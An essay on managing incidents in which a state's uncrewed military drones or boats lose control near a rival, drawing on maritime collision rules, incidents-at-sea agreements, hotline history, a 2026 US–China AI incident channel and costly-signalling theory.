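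State A could use a signal like this if its navy's nine-metre armed patrol boat, with nobody on board, lost its control link and headed for one of State B's frigates at 20 knots. However, the regulations excuse most vessels under 12 metres from showing the two lights that mean "not under command". If the boat shows them anyway, they only have to be visible from two nautical miles away, a distance it covers in six minutes. Ships can also broadcast "not under command" through AIS, the digital system that reports a vessel's identity and position. AIS reaches much further, but naval vessels often switch it off.

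A more basic problem is that the "not under command" signal covers a loss of steering but not a failure to respond to orders. A boat with a jammed rudder is not under command even if its operators can still see through its cameras and lock its gun. A boat that no longer responds to orders may still steer well and give way to every ship it meets while heading towards State B's harbour. The regulations don't require it to signal, although it gives State B more reason to worry than the boat with the jammed rudder.

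With no crew aboard, the boat must also turn on the lights itself, perhaps using a timer that starts the signal after a minute without a valid message from the operators. A timer would not detect software that receives orders and ignores them, so the operators would have to announce that kind of failure by radio. Aviation has a partial equivalent in transponder code 7400, which American air traffic controllers reserve for uncrewed aircraft that have lost their link. State A's drone could transmit such a code if the air force were willing to keep its transponder on during armed patrols near an enemy.

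The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has been slow to adapt its rules to ships without crews. In early 2024 CNAS reported that the agency expected to issue voluntary guidance in 2025 and binding rules in 2028. In June 2025 the agency's safety committee postponed adoption of the voluntary code to May 2026 and scheduled a binding code to take effect in January 2032. The code concerns cargo ships, so it would not bind State A's navy. The collision regulations do apply to naval vessels, and War on the Rocks lists the parts that need amending, including those on lights and sound signals, the role of a ship's master and the responsibility of remote operators.

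| Text | Who follows it | Does it cover uncrewed craft? | What it offers when a craft is out of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision regulations, 1972 | Seagoing vessels generally, including warships | Yes, but they assume people on board | The "not under command" signal, for a vessel that cannot steer |
| US–Soviet agreement, 1972 | The American and Russian navies | No | Exchange of information afterwards, through attachés |
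| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | 21 countries, voluntarily | It mentions aircraft but excludes vessels | Common signals, if a crew can send them |
| US–China memorandum, 2014 | The American and Chinese militaries | Ambiguous for aircraft; apparently not for vessels | No salvage without the owner's consent, if the craft counts as a military vessel or aircraft |

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

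In the 2021 CNAS study, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" to fill this gap. It would set rules for how autonomous aircraft and vessels behave when they meet another country's forces. It need not be legally binding, though they think it should be in writing.

The main advantage of an incidents-at-sea agreement is that it regulates conduct other countries can see. If State A promises that its uncrewed boat will never come within a kilometre of a foreign warship, State B's radar operators can check this every time the two meet. A promise that the boat's software is "cautious" is worth little because they can't check it. The operators would also notice early if the boat stopped keeping its distance, though they would not know why.

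CNAS also suggests marking autonomous craft with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts that show how much they do by themselves. It compares this to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. But the pilot is showing real missiles, and an owner could mark a craft misleadingly, a weakness CNAS more or less concedes. "Levels of autonomy" are also vague, particularly for craft that switch between modes. Even the operators of automated systems have sometimes misunderstood what their own machines were doing, and a foreign officer would understand them less well. If observers trusted a signal but misunderstood it, the signal could be more dangerous than having none.

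Areas that are off limits to autonomous systems are simpler. If State A and State B kept autonomous aircraft 50 km from the line instead of 20, the drone in the running example would need 16 minutes 40 seconds to reach it. With a fighter again starting 30 km behind the drone, State A could wait almost 13 minutes for the link to recover before sending the fighter, ten minutes longer than before. However, State A could then patrol a wide strip of its own territory only with crewed aircraft. CNAS warns that governments may also resist because leaving an area could look like weakening their claim to it. It therefore expects such zones to work best where both sides already accept that the territory is in dispute.

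The agreement would also provide for sharing information about deployments in disputed areas and for consultation between the militaries, possibly over a hotline.

Horowitz and Scharre would like the rules to be *self-enforcing*, so that breaking one harms whoever breaks it. In their examples from the laws of war, enemies fight to the death if an army refuses to take prisoners, and ignore real surrenders if it fakes them. A loss-of-control signal could work similarly. If State A used it to disguise a spying mission, State B would stop believing it, even when State A next used it honestly. That penalty may come too late to deter a commander who wants intelligence that night. It would be immediate if the signal also gave State B permission to destroy the craft once it came too close.

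The study also suggests that a country could announce that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will return fire. If every country did this, the result might be stable, since none would gain by firing first. But the rule would cause trouble with a runaway boat, which might return fire at State B's frigate after State A had asked the frigate to sink it, or at State A's own ship when it tried. A "shoot second" rule therefore needs an exception for craft that are out of control, and this has to be in the boat's software before the link fails.

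Prize law, an older set of rules at sea, also shows where an agreement like this is likely to fail. European states developed it between the 12th and 19th centuries to govern whom a warship or privateer could attack, how it marked itself and how it treated captured crews. It suited ships that spent long periods beyond the reach of orders, much as autonomous craft do. Submarines in the First World War could comply only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and the rules gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. The 1972 negotiators avoided a related problem by leaving out encounters between submarines, at American insistence, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Uncrewed submarines will probably be the last machines to get rules, because a submarine that announces its position or its faults gives up its main advantage, concealment.

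The autonomous incidents agreement is still only a proposal. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* renews the proposal and suggests building the agreement on the maritime safety talks between the United States and China. Those talks continued in 2025, with meetings in Shanghai in April and Hawaii in November. There was some interest on the Chinese side in February 2020, when Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, advocated confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

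### Shugart's plan and the South China Sea exercise

In a 2024 CNAS study, Shugart is more cautious about what Washington and Beijing might sign, and proposes three stages. The United States and its allies would first declare that they will apply the existing Pacific rules to their own uncrewed craft. Washington would then negotiate small amendments with China requiring both countries to do the same. The last and most ambitious stage would add new commitments, such as working radio frequencies for communicating with uncrewed craft, a ban on putting nuclear weapons on them, and a way to announce that a craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control.

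Leaving that signal until last seems a mistake. A state can unilaterally announce what its drones will do when they lose their link, such as transmit a certain code and turn away from the border. Links fail fairly often, so the neighbour would get repeated chances to check whether the drones behave as announced.

Shugart tested the options in a tabletop exercise, in which experts talk through a crisis in assigned roles. Shugart developed it with Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* gives the fullest public account. The scenario was set in 2030, six years after the exercise took place. China was making incursions into waters and airspace it disputes with the Philippines, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier and its escorts to support its ally. Both sides also deployed large numbers of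 uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft, some controlled remotely and others by AI.

The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the new rules even if China rejected them, or accepted them and then cheated. Shugart gave Breaking Defense three reasons. The United States would give up little, since it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. A public declaration would put some pressure on China. And there is less confusion when only one side's machines behave erratically than when both sides' do, just as a careful driver has fewer accidents even when other drivers are reckless.

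The exercise also suggested, according to War on the Rocks, that confidence-building measures might be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when both governments could find uncrewed craft useful because they are expendable. Shooting down a drone lets a government show anger without killing anyone, which Shugart describes as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. A government might not want rules that protected drones from this. The study's draft terms accommodate that by letting either side exempt uncrewed craft from everything except the nuclear ban, at any time and for as long as it liked.

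This is one exercise, and the same person devised the options, convened the players and wrote up the result, so it shows what some informed people think, not what Beijing would do. The warning about crises is still the more believable of the two findings, because it goes against the report's own recommendations. The exemption clause would deprive State A of the rules' protection just when a stray drone was most dangerous. But a state that has to declare an exemption at least tells its rival that the rules no longer apply, which is safer than letting the rival go on relying on them.

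### What the owner may do to its own boat

All these texts cover what one side's craft may do to the other's. None covers how State A can stop its own patrol boat as it runs towards State B's frigate, and some of their rules would make this harder. A State A destroyer chasing the boat might have to cut through State B's formation. If the destroyer aimed its gun at the boat, it would also be aiming at the frigate beyond, which would look exactly like the mock attack that the 1972 agreement forbids. Three to five days' notice is impossible in an emergency, and a message sent through the attachés would arrive too late.

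State A has more legal freedom on the high seas than at a land border, because there is no foreign territory to violate. It can chase and sink its own property without asking anyone, as long as it does not endanger other ships. But it has no accepted way of doing so that State B's captain will recognise. Navies could add one to an incidents agreement fairly easily. The owner would announce on a common frequency which craft it was about to destroy, approach from the side, as a fighter should near the ceasefire line, and keep every other weapon pointed away. The other captain would turn clear if there was room, and could fire on the runaway craft if it came within an agreed distance.

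The 1972 agreement's procedures would be useful after the incident. State A could send its account through the attaché within days, and the annual review could compare that account with State B's radar recordings. The delegations would also see the year's failures together, and might notice that three boats with the same software had failed in the same way in time to prevent a fourth failure.

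## What hotlines have carried and why some calls failed

State A needs a *hotline* to explain a fighter that is already chasing a runaway drone, because attachés and annual reviews deal with an incident only after it is over. A hotline is a standing link that two governments or militaries keep open for use in a crisis. Some hotlines connect leaders, while others connect military headquarters or offices that do little except exchange standard notices. These types differ in who receives a message and how quickly it arrives.

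### The 1963 link between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the US government needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, sent his urgent reports to Moscow by commercial telegram, which a messenger collected from the embassy by bicycle. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to build a direct link between their capitals, and it opened on 30 August.

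The Washington-Moscow hotline carried text between teleprinters in the Pentagon and in Moscow, over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup. Each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the receiver. Text is slower than a telephone call, but it leaves a record and gives both leaders time to think. To authenticate messages, each country delivered random key tapes through its embassy in the other capital. Only a sender with the matching tape could produce a readable message.

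Operators tested the link between Washington and Moscow every hour, and the Americans liked to use passages of literature as test messages. The tests were worthwhile because the cable could be damaged by accident. A Danish bulldozer driver once cut it near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up. The two countries added satellite circuits in the 1970s and fax machines in the 1980s.

The 1963 agreement requires each government to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government but sets no time limit. An operator receives the message, linguists translate it and advisers discuss it before the leader decides what to do. This process is sensible for questions of war and peace but slow for dealing with a malfunctioning drone.

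The link carried its first crisis messages on 5 June 1967, the opening day of the Six-Day War. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, discovered that morning that the line ended at the Pentagon, and had it extended to the White House. The American operators asked their Soviet counterparts how to address the premier, Alexei Kosygin. The Soviets answered "Comrade Kosygin", so President Johnson's reply began that way, and officials in Moscow wondered whether he was making fun of them. Both problems were easy to fix, but almost four years of testing had missed them because the tests covered only the machines.

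### The *Liberty* message of 8 June 1967

Three days later, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the coast of Sinai, and killed 34 of its crew. Washington did not know at first who had attacked it. The American aircraft carriers *Saratoga* and *America*, near Crete, launched aircraft to help the ship.

The aircraft would be flying towards Egypt, which the Soviet Union supported. For two days, Egypt's government had accused American carrier aircraft of taking part in Israel's air attacks, and Soviet warships were following the American fleet. A Soviet captain who saw the launch could reasonably have concluded that American aircraft had joined the attacks or were about to.

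Israel then told the American embassy in Tel Aviv that it had attacked the ship by mistake. At 11.17 a.m. Washington time, Johnson sent Kosygin a hotline message of about 90 words, saying that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the *Liberty* in error and that the *Saratoga* was sending aircraft to the scene. He added that "investigation is the sole purpose of this flight of aircraft", and asked Kosygin to make sure the proper parties knew. He had also given the message to a Soviet diplomat in Washington, in case that route was quicker. About an hour later, Kosygin replied that he had immediately passed the message to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

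This hotline exchange is the closest to State A's problem. The United States was sending combat aircraft towards a rival's partner for a reason that nobody could see on radar, and it used the hotline so that the rival would not misread the flight. The message is also a good model for State A. Without waiting for a full account of the attack, Johnson said what had happened, which ship was launching the aircraft and why, and who else needed to know.

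But Johnson sent the message more than three hours after the attack began at about 8 a.m. Washington time, and American naval records indicate that the fleet had already recalled its aircraft by about 10.40. The Soviets therefore had no explanation while those aircraft were in the air, yet they didn't overreact. The exchange probably reassured Moscow, but it is hard to show that it prevented anything.

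Johnson's message also left out that the fleet had armed its aircraft and authorised the pilots to use force to protect the ship. A Soviet observer who saw missiles under the wings could have called "investigation" a lie. State A should avoid this mistake by saying plainly that its fighter is armed and will fire at the drone.

Two days later, Kosygin warned over the hotline that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was in the White House and checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained the word "military". Johnson then had the fleet turn towards Syria and deliberately sent no explanation, because he wanted the Soviets to notice. If State A has a hotline and doesn't use it, State B may assume that the silence is deliberate.

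### Military lines and notification centres

A military line connects officers who control forces or work close to those who do. From 2015 the American and Russian militaries used one to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. It ran between an American air operations centre in Qatar and a Russian airbase in Syria, and Russian speakers staffed the American end. A caller could reach someone who was following the same aircraft on radar without going through either capital.

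The officer who answers a hotline can pass on only what he knows and is willing to admit. On 7 February 2018, a force that included Russian mercenaries advanced on an American outpost near Khasham, in eastern Syria. The Americans called the Russians, who denied having any forces there. American aircraft and artillery then killed many of the attackers.

Some military lines are also slow to connect. On 10 May 2025, during several days of fighting between India and Pakistan, Pakistan's diplomats asked at 12.37 p.m. for a call between the two armies' directors general of military operations. According to India's foreign ministry, the Pakistanis had technical trouble with the hotline, and the Indian officer was then available at 3.35 p.m., almost three hours after the request. On the call, the two men agreed to stop the fighting from 5 p.m.

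The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle routine notices. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to create them and opened them the following April. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one in the defence ministry. Staff at both work around the clock, sending each other notices of missile launches and other events that treaties require the two countries to report. Most notices follow a numbered format with fixed fields, so the receiving officer can tell the type of event from the number and needs little translation. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices before Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

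This routine has held up surprisingly well. In November 2024, when US-Russian relations were about as bad as at any time since the Cold War, Russia fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It notified Washington through the centres about 30 minutes beforehand, and the Kremlin's spokesman described the notice as automatic. A duty officer only had to send a form, so the notice didn't depend on a minister who might have refused to make the call.

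The 1987 agreement lets either side send extra messages as a gesture of goodwill, which would cover a message about a stray drone, although the governments did not set the centres up to manage crises. In 2013 the two countries also agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used that channel to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. State A could use a similar channel to report a runaway software agent.

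| | Leaders' line | Military line | Notification centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Washington–Moscow link, 1963 | US–Russian line for Syria, 2015 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 |
| Who answers | An operator, who alerts the leader's staff | A duty officer at a headquarters | A watch officer, at any hour |
| Translation | The receiving side translates free text | A bilingual officer or an interpreter | Mostly unnecessary, because the form has fixed fields |
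| Authentication | Encryption with keys exchanged beforehand | A dedicated circuit, and often a familiar voice | A closed, encrypted network |
| Time to a decision-maker | Often tens of minutes | Minutes if the officer has authority, hours if a senior officer must take the call | Depends on whom the watch officer has to alert |
| What it does best | Explaining a government's intentions | Keeping forces apart | Sending routine facts quickly, even when relations are bad |

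### The call that China declined

Just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for talks between the two militaries.

By then the balloon was in the sea, so the refusal did not cause an accident, and it doesn't show that a Chinese duty officer would ignore an urgent warning. China, the owner state, did more harm by staying silent during the week its balloon was over North America. If the balloon had really strayed, as Beijing maintained, Chinese officials could have reported it on the first day, just as India could have called Pakistan about its missile in 2022.

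The refusal also fits a pattern of unanswered calls and cancelled talks. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officers by telephone. The two defence ministries set up a direct telephone link in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, the White House official responsible for Asia, complained that China's hotlines had rung for hours in empty rooms. In August 2022 China cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

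American officials tend to treat a hotline as safety equipment, which two countries need most when they are quarrelling. Chinese officials more often treat military dialogue as the product of a good political relationship, so suspending it is a normal way to show displeasure. Some Chinese analysts also compare crisis lines to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to go faster. In June 2023 Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, told a conference in Singapore that the way to avoid accidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' waters and airspace. This position is coherent because, if the danger of a collision discourages American patrols, a line that makes collisions less dangerous weakens a deterrent that benefits China.

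Some calls to China may also go unanswered because the duty officer has no instructions yet. The officer probably cannot discuss an incident with a foreign military until senior leaders have decided what to say. If so, the remedy is to give the officer permission in advance to receive certain messages. Malfunction reports would suit this arrangement because the caller is admitting a fault and the officer concedes nothing by writing it down.

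### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a line for incidents involving AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the idea with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet accepted it.

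Both governments announced an agreement after President Xi's visit to Washington that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet as saying that the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses nearly the same wording but refers to "AI incidents". The difference is probably just branding, but a duty officer would have to know whether the channel covers a patrol drone's autopilot, which is a kind of AI that nobody would call superintelligent.

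Neither sentence defines an incident, names the office that will answer, or sets a response time. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the Chinese statement as "light on details".

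The US and Chinese governments may have different incidents in mind. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the AI dialogue was meant to prevent "misuse and abuse", according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). That phrase suggests a concern with criminals or terrorists more than with a state's own malfunctioning system. The White House also wants to keep the arrangement limited. Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

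A week after the announcement, Bessent still described the alert system as something the United States would propose (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He assumed Beijing would agree, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026). Most likely, the presidents had agreed that a channel should exist and left officials to work out what it would be.

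News reports in November about a direct alert channel between the US and China come from a speech Bessent gave in New York on the 10th, which did not announce a working line. The two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which draws on the Treasury's text, adds that each country would promptly report serious incidents involving its own models, and lists the channel among the things the two sides *expect* to do. Bessent gave no start date and did not explain how either side would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

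Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government appears to have announced since then that the alert channel has opened.

Making each country responsible for reporting its own models is a good start, because the owner usually knows about a fault first. The rule also seems to include private companies' models, which would have covered OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal had it happened in China. But it fits State A's drone badly, because if the drone's radio has failed and its software is working as designed, State A could honestly decide that no AI incident has occurred.

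A separate military agreement would be more useful for a drone. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in September that the Chinese and US militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Officials from both sides met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed adding channels and communicating faster, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's defence ministry described the talks as a way to avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation", according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). In mid-November, disagreements within the US administration were slowing progress on the memorandum, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Russian magazine Профиль in *США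 и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026).

As the September summit ended, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, published *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The paper notes that the two presidents finished without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. It argues that Washington and Beijing need a "habit of talking" before the first crisis. The history of the older lines supports this. Soviet and American operators had exchanged messages every hour for almost four years before the Six-Day War, whereas the American and Chinese defence ministries have mostly used their link for occasional calls between senior people. Duty officers need the habit too, because regular meetings between ministers will not help an air-defence officer at 3 a.m. who has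 never spoken to his counterpart.

### Could any of these lines help State A in 400 seconds?

A leaders' line would be much too slow. Kosygin took about an hour to answer Johnson's message about the *Liberty*. In that time State A's drone would fly 180 km and be 160 km inside State B. A notification centre would get the message to a watch officer quickly, but that officer would be in a ministry in the capital and would still have to find whoever commands the air defences near the border. A line between the two military headquarters might be quick enough if a duty officer could take the call, but not if the call had to wait for a general. Nobody can yet judge the US–China AI channel, because the two governments haven't announced who will answer it.

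The earlier examples assumed that State A calls after one minute and that the message reaches a responsible officer in State B two minutes later. Suppose State A's air-defence centre has a direct line to its counterpart in State B. Connecting the call takes 15 seconds, exchanging code words 15, reading out a prepared form 30, and reading it back 15. That leaves 45 seconds for the person who answered to alert the officer who controls the missiles. Two minutes is therefore possible, but a delay at any step could make the message late.

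If State A's duty officer needs a superior's permission and gets it in three minutes, which would be quick, the call begins at the four-minute mark. State B's officer learns of the fault at six minutes, when the drone is 2 km from the line. A fighter that left at 2 minutes 56 seconds, the last safe moment, will already have reached the drone and fired. State B will have watched the whole chase without an explanation, as the Soviets did in 1967, but from much closer.

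State A's duty officer therefore needs standing authority to call, and State B's needs standing authority to accept the message and pass it to the air defences. The two states should also agree in writing that a report neither admits nor excuses a breach of law, so that lawyers need not approve each call.

The officers on the hotline also need a form that works without an interpreter. It could be a numbered list of messages in both languages, like the notices that the risk reduction centres exchange. State A's officer would read out the number for "our aircraft, out of control, armed", followed by its position, height, course and speed. A second number would mean that an armed fighter is following the aircraft and will shoot it down before it reaches the line. A third would mean that State B may destroy the aircraft if it crosses. The officers should confirm their identities with code words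 that change daily, because a third party that wanted to start a fight could now use software to imitate a familiar voice.

Each centre should test the hotline every day with a practice form, so that the officers on every shift have used it. It would also be sensible to report every lost link with a drone near the boundary, even when the drone turns for home by itself. State B's officers would get used to these reports and could check each one against their own radar. That experience would help them judge a serious report, because a state that had sent a drone deliberately could read out the same form.

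The two governments must also promise to keep the line open during a quarrel, which is probably the hardest promise to get from a government that shares China's view of hotlines. They could make agreement easier by keeping the line separate from their political dialogue. Its officers would exchange only forms about aircraft, and ministers could still show displeasure in other ways, such as canceling a summit.

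If nobody answers within 15 seconds, State A's officer should read the same form on the international emergency radio frequency, which State B's controllers and pilots may be monitoring. At the same time, State A can send a written notice to State B's capital and a message to its leader. Both will arrive after the drone, but they may reach State B's government while it is deciding how to respond.

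## Proving that a malfunction was a malfunction

State B cannot tell an accident from an attack by State A's message alone. State A's duty officer can read out the form for an armed aircraft out of control even if the report is false. A government that had sent the drone on purpose would also want State B to believe the drone had malfunctioned, at least until it reached its target.

Governments have falsely blamed malfunctions before. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside its territory. American officials announced that a weather research aircraft had gone missing after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen, and that it might have flown over the border on autopilot. NASA showed reporters a U-2 newly painted with NASA markings. On 7 May Khrushchev revealed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive and in Soviet custody. The United States had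 to admit the spying, and a summit in Paris collapsed later that month. The Soviet Union could disprove the story quickly because it had the pilot as well as the wreck, but a state that shoots down a drone has no pilot to question.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Political scientists call a message *cheap talk* if a liar can send it as easily as an honest person can. A *costly signal* is a statement or act that would leave a liar worse off. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that the honest sender need not lose anything, because the loss to a dishonest sender is what discourages imitation. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, Jervis made a related distinction in 1970 between cheap signals and *indices*, which are too costly to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. A burnt-out radio in the wreck is closer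 to an index than any statement by State A's ambassador.

An invitation to destroy the machine can be much stronger evidence of an accident than a notice. Suppose 40 of 100 incidents like State A's are deliberate and 60 are accidents, so State B initially puts the chance of a deliberate act at 40%. If owners send a notice after 30 of the 60 accidents and 10 of the 40 deliberate acts, a notice is twice as likely after an accident. Ten of the 40 notices are lies, so a notice should lower State B's estimate to 25%. If owners invite the other side to destroy the machine after 30 of the accidents but only 2 of the deliberate acts, an invitation is ten times as likely after an accident. Two of the 32 invitations are lies, so an invitation should lower the estimate to about 6%.

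The general rule, named after the 18th-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, works with odds. State B starts with odds of 40 to 60 that the act was deliberate and divides them by the number of times likelier the evidence is after an accident. The same evidence leads to different conclusions from different starting points:

| State B's starting estimate of a deliberate act | After a notice | After an invitation to destroy the drone |
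|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 2% |
| 40% | 25% | 6% |
| 80% | 67% | 29% |

All these numbers are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them. A month of shelling would raise the starting estimate of an attack, and a year of quiet patrols would lower it. The value of a notice as evidence depends on how often attackers send one too. If attackers learned that notices work and sent them in 20 of their 40 cases, a notice would be equally likely after an attack or a malfunction, and State B should keep its estimate of an attack at 40%.

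State B should also treat silence as evidence. On the original figures, 30 accidents and 30 deliberate acts produce no notice, so if nobody calls, State B should raise its estimate that the act was deliberate to 50%. If the two states had agreed to report malfunctions, and owners did so after 54 of 60 accidents while attackers falsely claimed a malfunction in 18 of 40 cases, silence would raise the estimate to 79%. This gives an honest state good reason to call, but silence would also count against an owner that has not noticed the fault, as Soviet officers had not when their empty fighter flew to Belgium.

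A telephone call also has drawbacks for an attacker that are easy to overlook. It alerts State B's air defences, which an attacker would prefer to surprise, and it harms an attacker even more if it gives the position of a low-flying drone that State B's radar has not yet found. Even statements without such drawbacks can matter. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) presents a model in which an adversary's cheap talk changes perceptions of its intentions.

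Yoder argues that reassuring a rival is generally harder than threatening one, because the best-known reassuring signals harm even honest states, often by leaving them more vulnerable. Honest states therefore hesitate to send them, which makes it easier for dishonest states to pass as honest. Inviting State B to destroy the drone avoids much of this problem. If the drone really is out of control, State A has already partly lost it, whereas an attacker would be giving up the attack. However, the drone may contain secrets that State A wants to protect. And a state that sent a cheap drone only to see which radars switch on would lose very little by inviting State B to shoot it down. The invitation might then be only twice as likely after an accident as after such a probe, which would put State B's estimate back at 25%.

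The estimate matters less for whether State B shoots at an armed drone than for what it does next. Bombing State A's airbase would be reckless if the estimate were 6%, but some governments would be tempted to do it at 67%.

State A can make its account more credible through several kinds of costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes *sinking costs*, which leaders incur in advance, from *tying hands*, which costs them only if they later break their word. State A would sink a cost by shooting down its own drone, and tie its hands by publicly promising to let inspectors examine the wreck. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek) adds *installment costs*, which the sender incurs in the future, and *reducible costs*, which the sender incurs at once but can partly recover. Grounding the fleet while inspectors check it would be an installment cost. Better flight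 recorders would be a reducible cost, since they also help State A's own engineers find faults.

In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when low. This is mildly encouraging for modest purchases such as recorders, although air-defence officers may not react as the experimental participants did. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the same four mechanisms to AI and counts investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. It also warns that openness meant as a signal can conflict with security.

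### What State B can check while the drone is in the air

Little of this evidence is available in the first 400 seconds. In the 2024 study for CNAS, Shugart listed what one military can and cannot readily verify about another's uncrewed craft. The last column applies this list to a claim of malfunction.

| Fact about the craft | Can State B check it from outside? | What it adds to a claim of malfunction |
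|---|---|---|
| Position, speed and height | Yes, if State B can detect the craft | A straight, steady track fits a lost link better than a track that weaves between radars |
| Markings, lights and broadcasts | Yes, by comparing them with other sensors | A lost-link code supports the claim only if the track fits it |
| Conventional weapons | Sometimes, by eye | They show the danger but not the intention |
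| Everyday behaviour | Yes, over months | State B can tell whether today's flight is unusual |
| Remote control or autonomy | Not readily | State A has to prove this in some other way |
| Instructions for responding to an attack | Not readily | State B cannot tell whether the drone will shoot back |
| Which state owns it, and whether a contractor operates it | Not readily | State A has to say so |
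| How many craft are nearby | Not readily | State B cannot rule out a second drone |
| Nuclear weapons on board | Not readily | A reassurance from State A is only a statement |
| How the owner will react to losing it | Not readily | Consent to the shot helps, but governments can change their minds |

CNAS recommends basing agreements on facts that rivals can check, because when trust is low, promises about facts they can't check lead rivals to suspect cheating, whether or not it is happening.

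The best evidence during the event is still the sight of State A's fighter destroying the drone on State A's own side. Multiplying the weight of this evidence by that of the notice would overstate their combined effect, because a state prepared to stage the shootdown would certainly make the call as well. For example, if a shootdown is ten times more likely after an accident than after an attack, multiplying that by the notice's factor of two would lower State B's estimate of an attack from 40% to about 3%, which is too low.

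### What the wreck shows

Inquiries in Finland show how slowly better evidence arrives. In early September 2026 a drone was found on shoreline rocks in the islands off Porvoo, in southern Finland. The Finnish Border Guard judged from its exterior that it was probably a Geoscan 701, a Russian-made model. Both government bodies and civilians fly that model, so the Border Guard could not yet confirm who had operated it, from which country or for what purpose, according to Demokraatti's *Pellingin droonista alueloukkaustutkinta* (2026). InternetUA's *Знайдений у Фінляндії безпілотник виявився російським Geoscan 701* (2026) reported that the drone had no explosives on board.

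Russian authorities had told Finland by 4 September that a survey drone was missing, according to Kaleva's *Ministeri Häkkänen* (2026). Six days later the Border Guard said the drone had probably come from Russia, gone out of control, run out of fuel and fallen into the sea outside Finnish territory. Demokraatti's *Rajavartiolaitos* (2026) noted that investigators were still going through its data. News of a firmer finding came only in December, when UNN's *У Фінляндії з'ясували, як російський безпілотник опинився на узбережжі країни* (2026) reported that the drone had lost control in Russia and a current had carried it to Finland.

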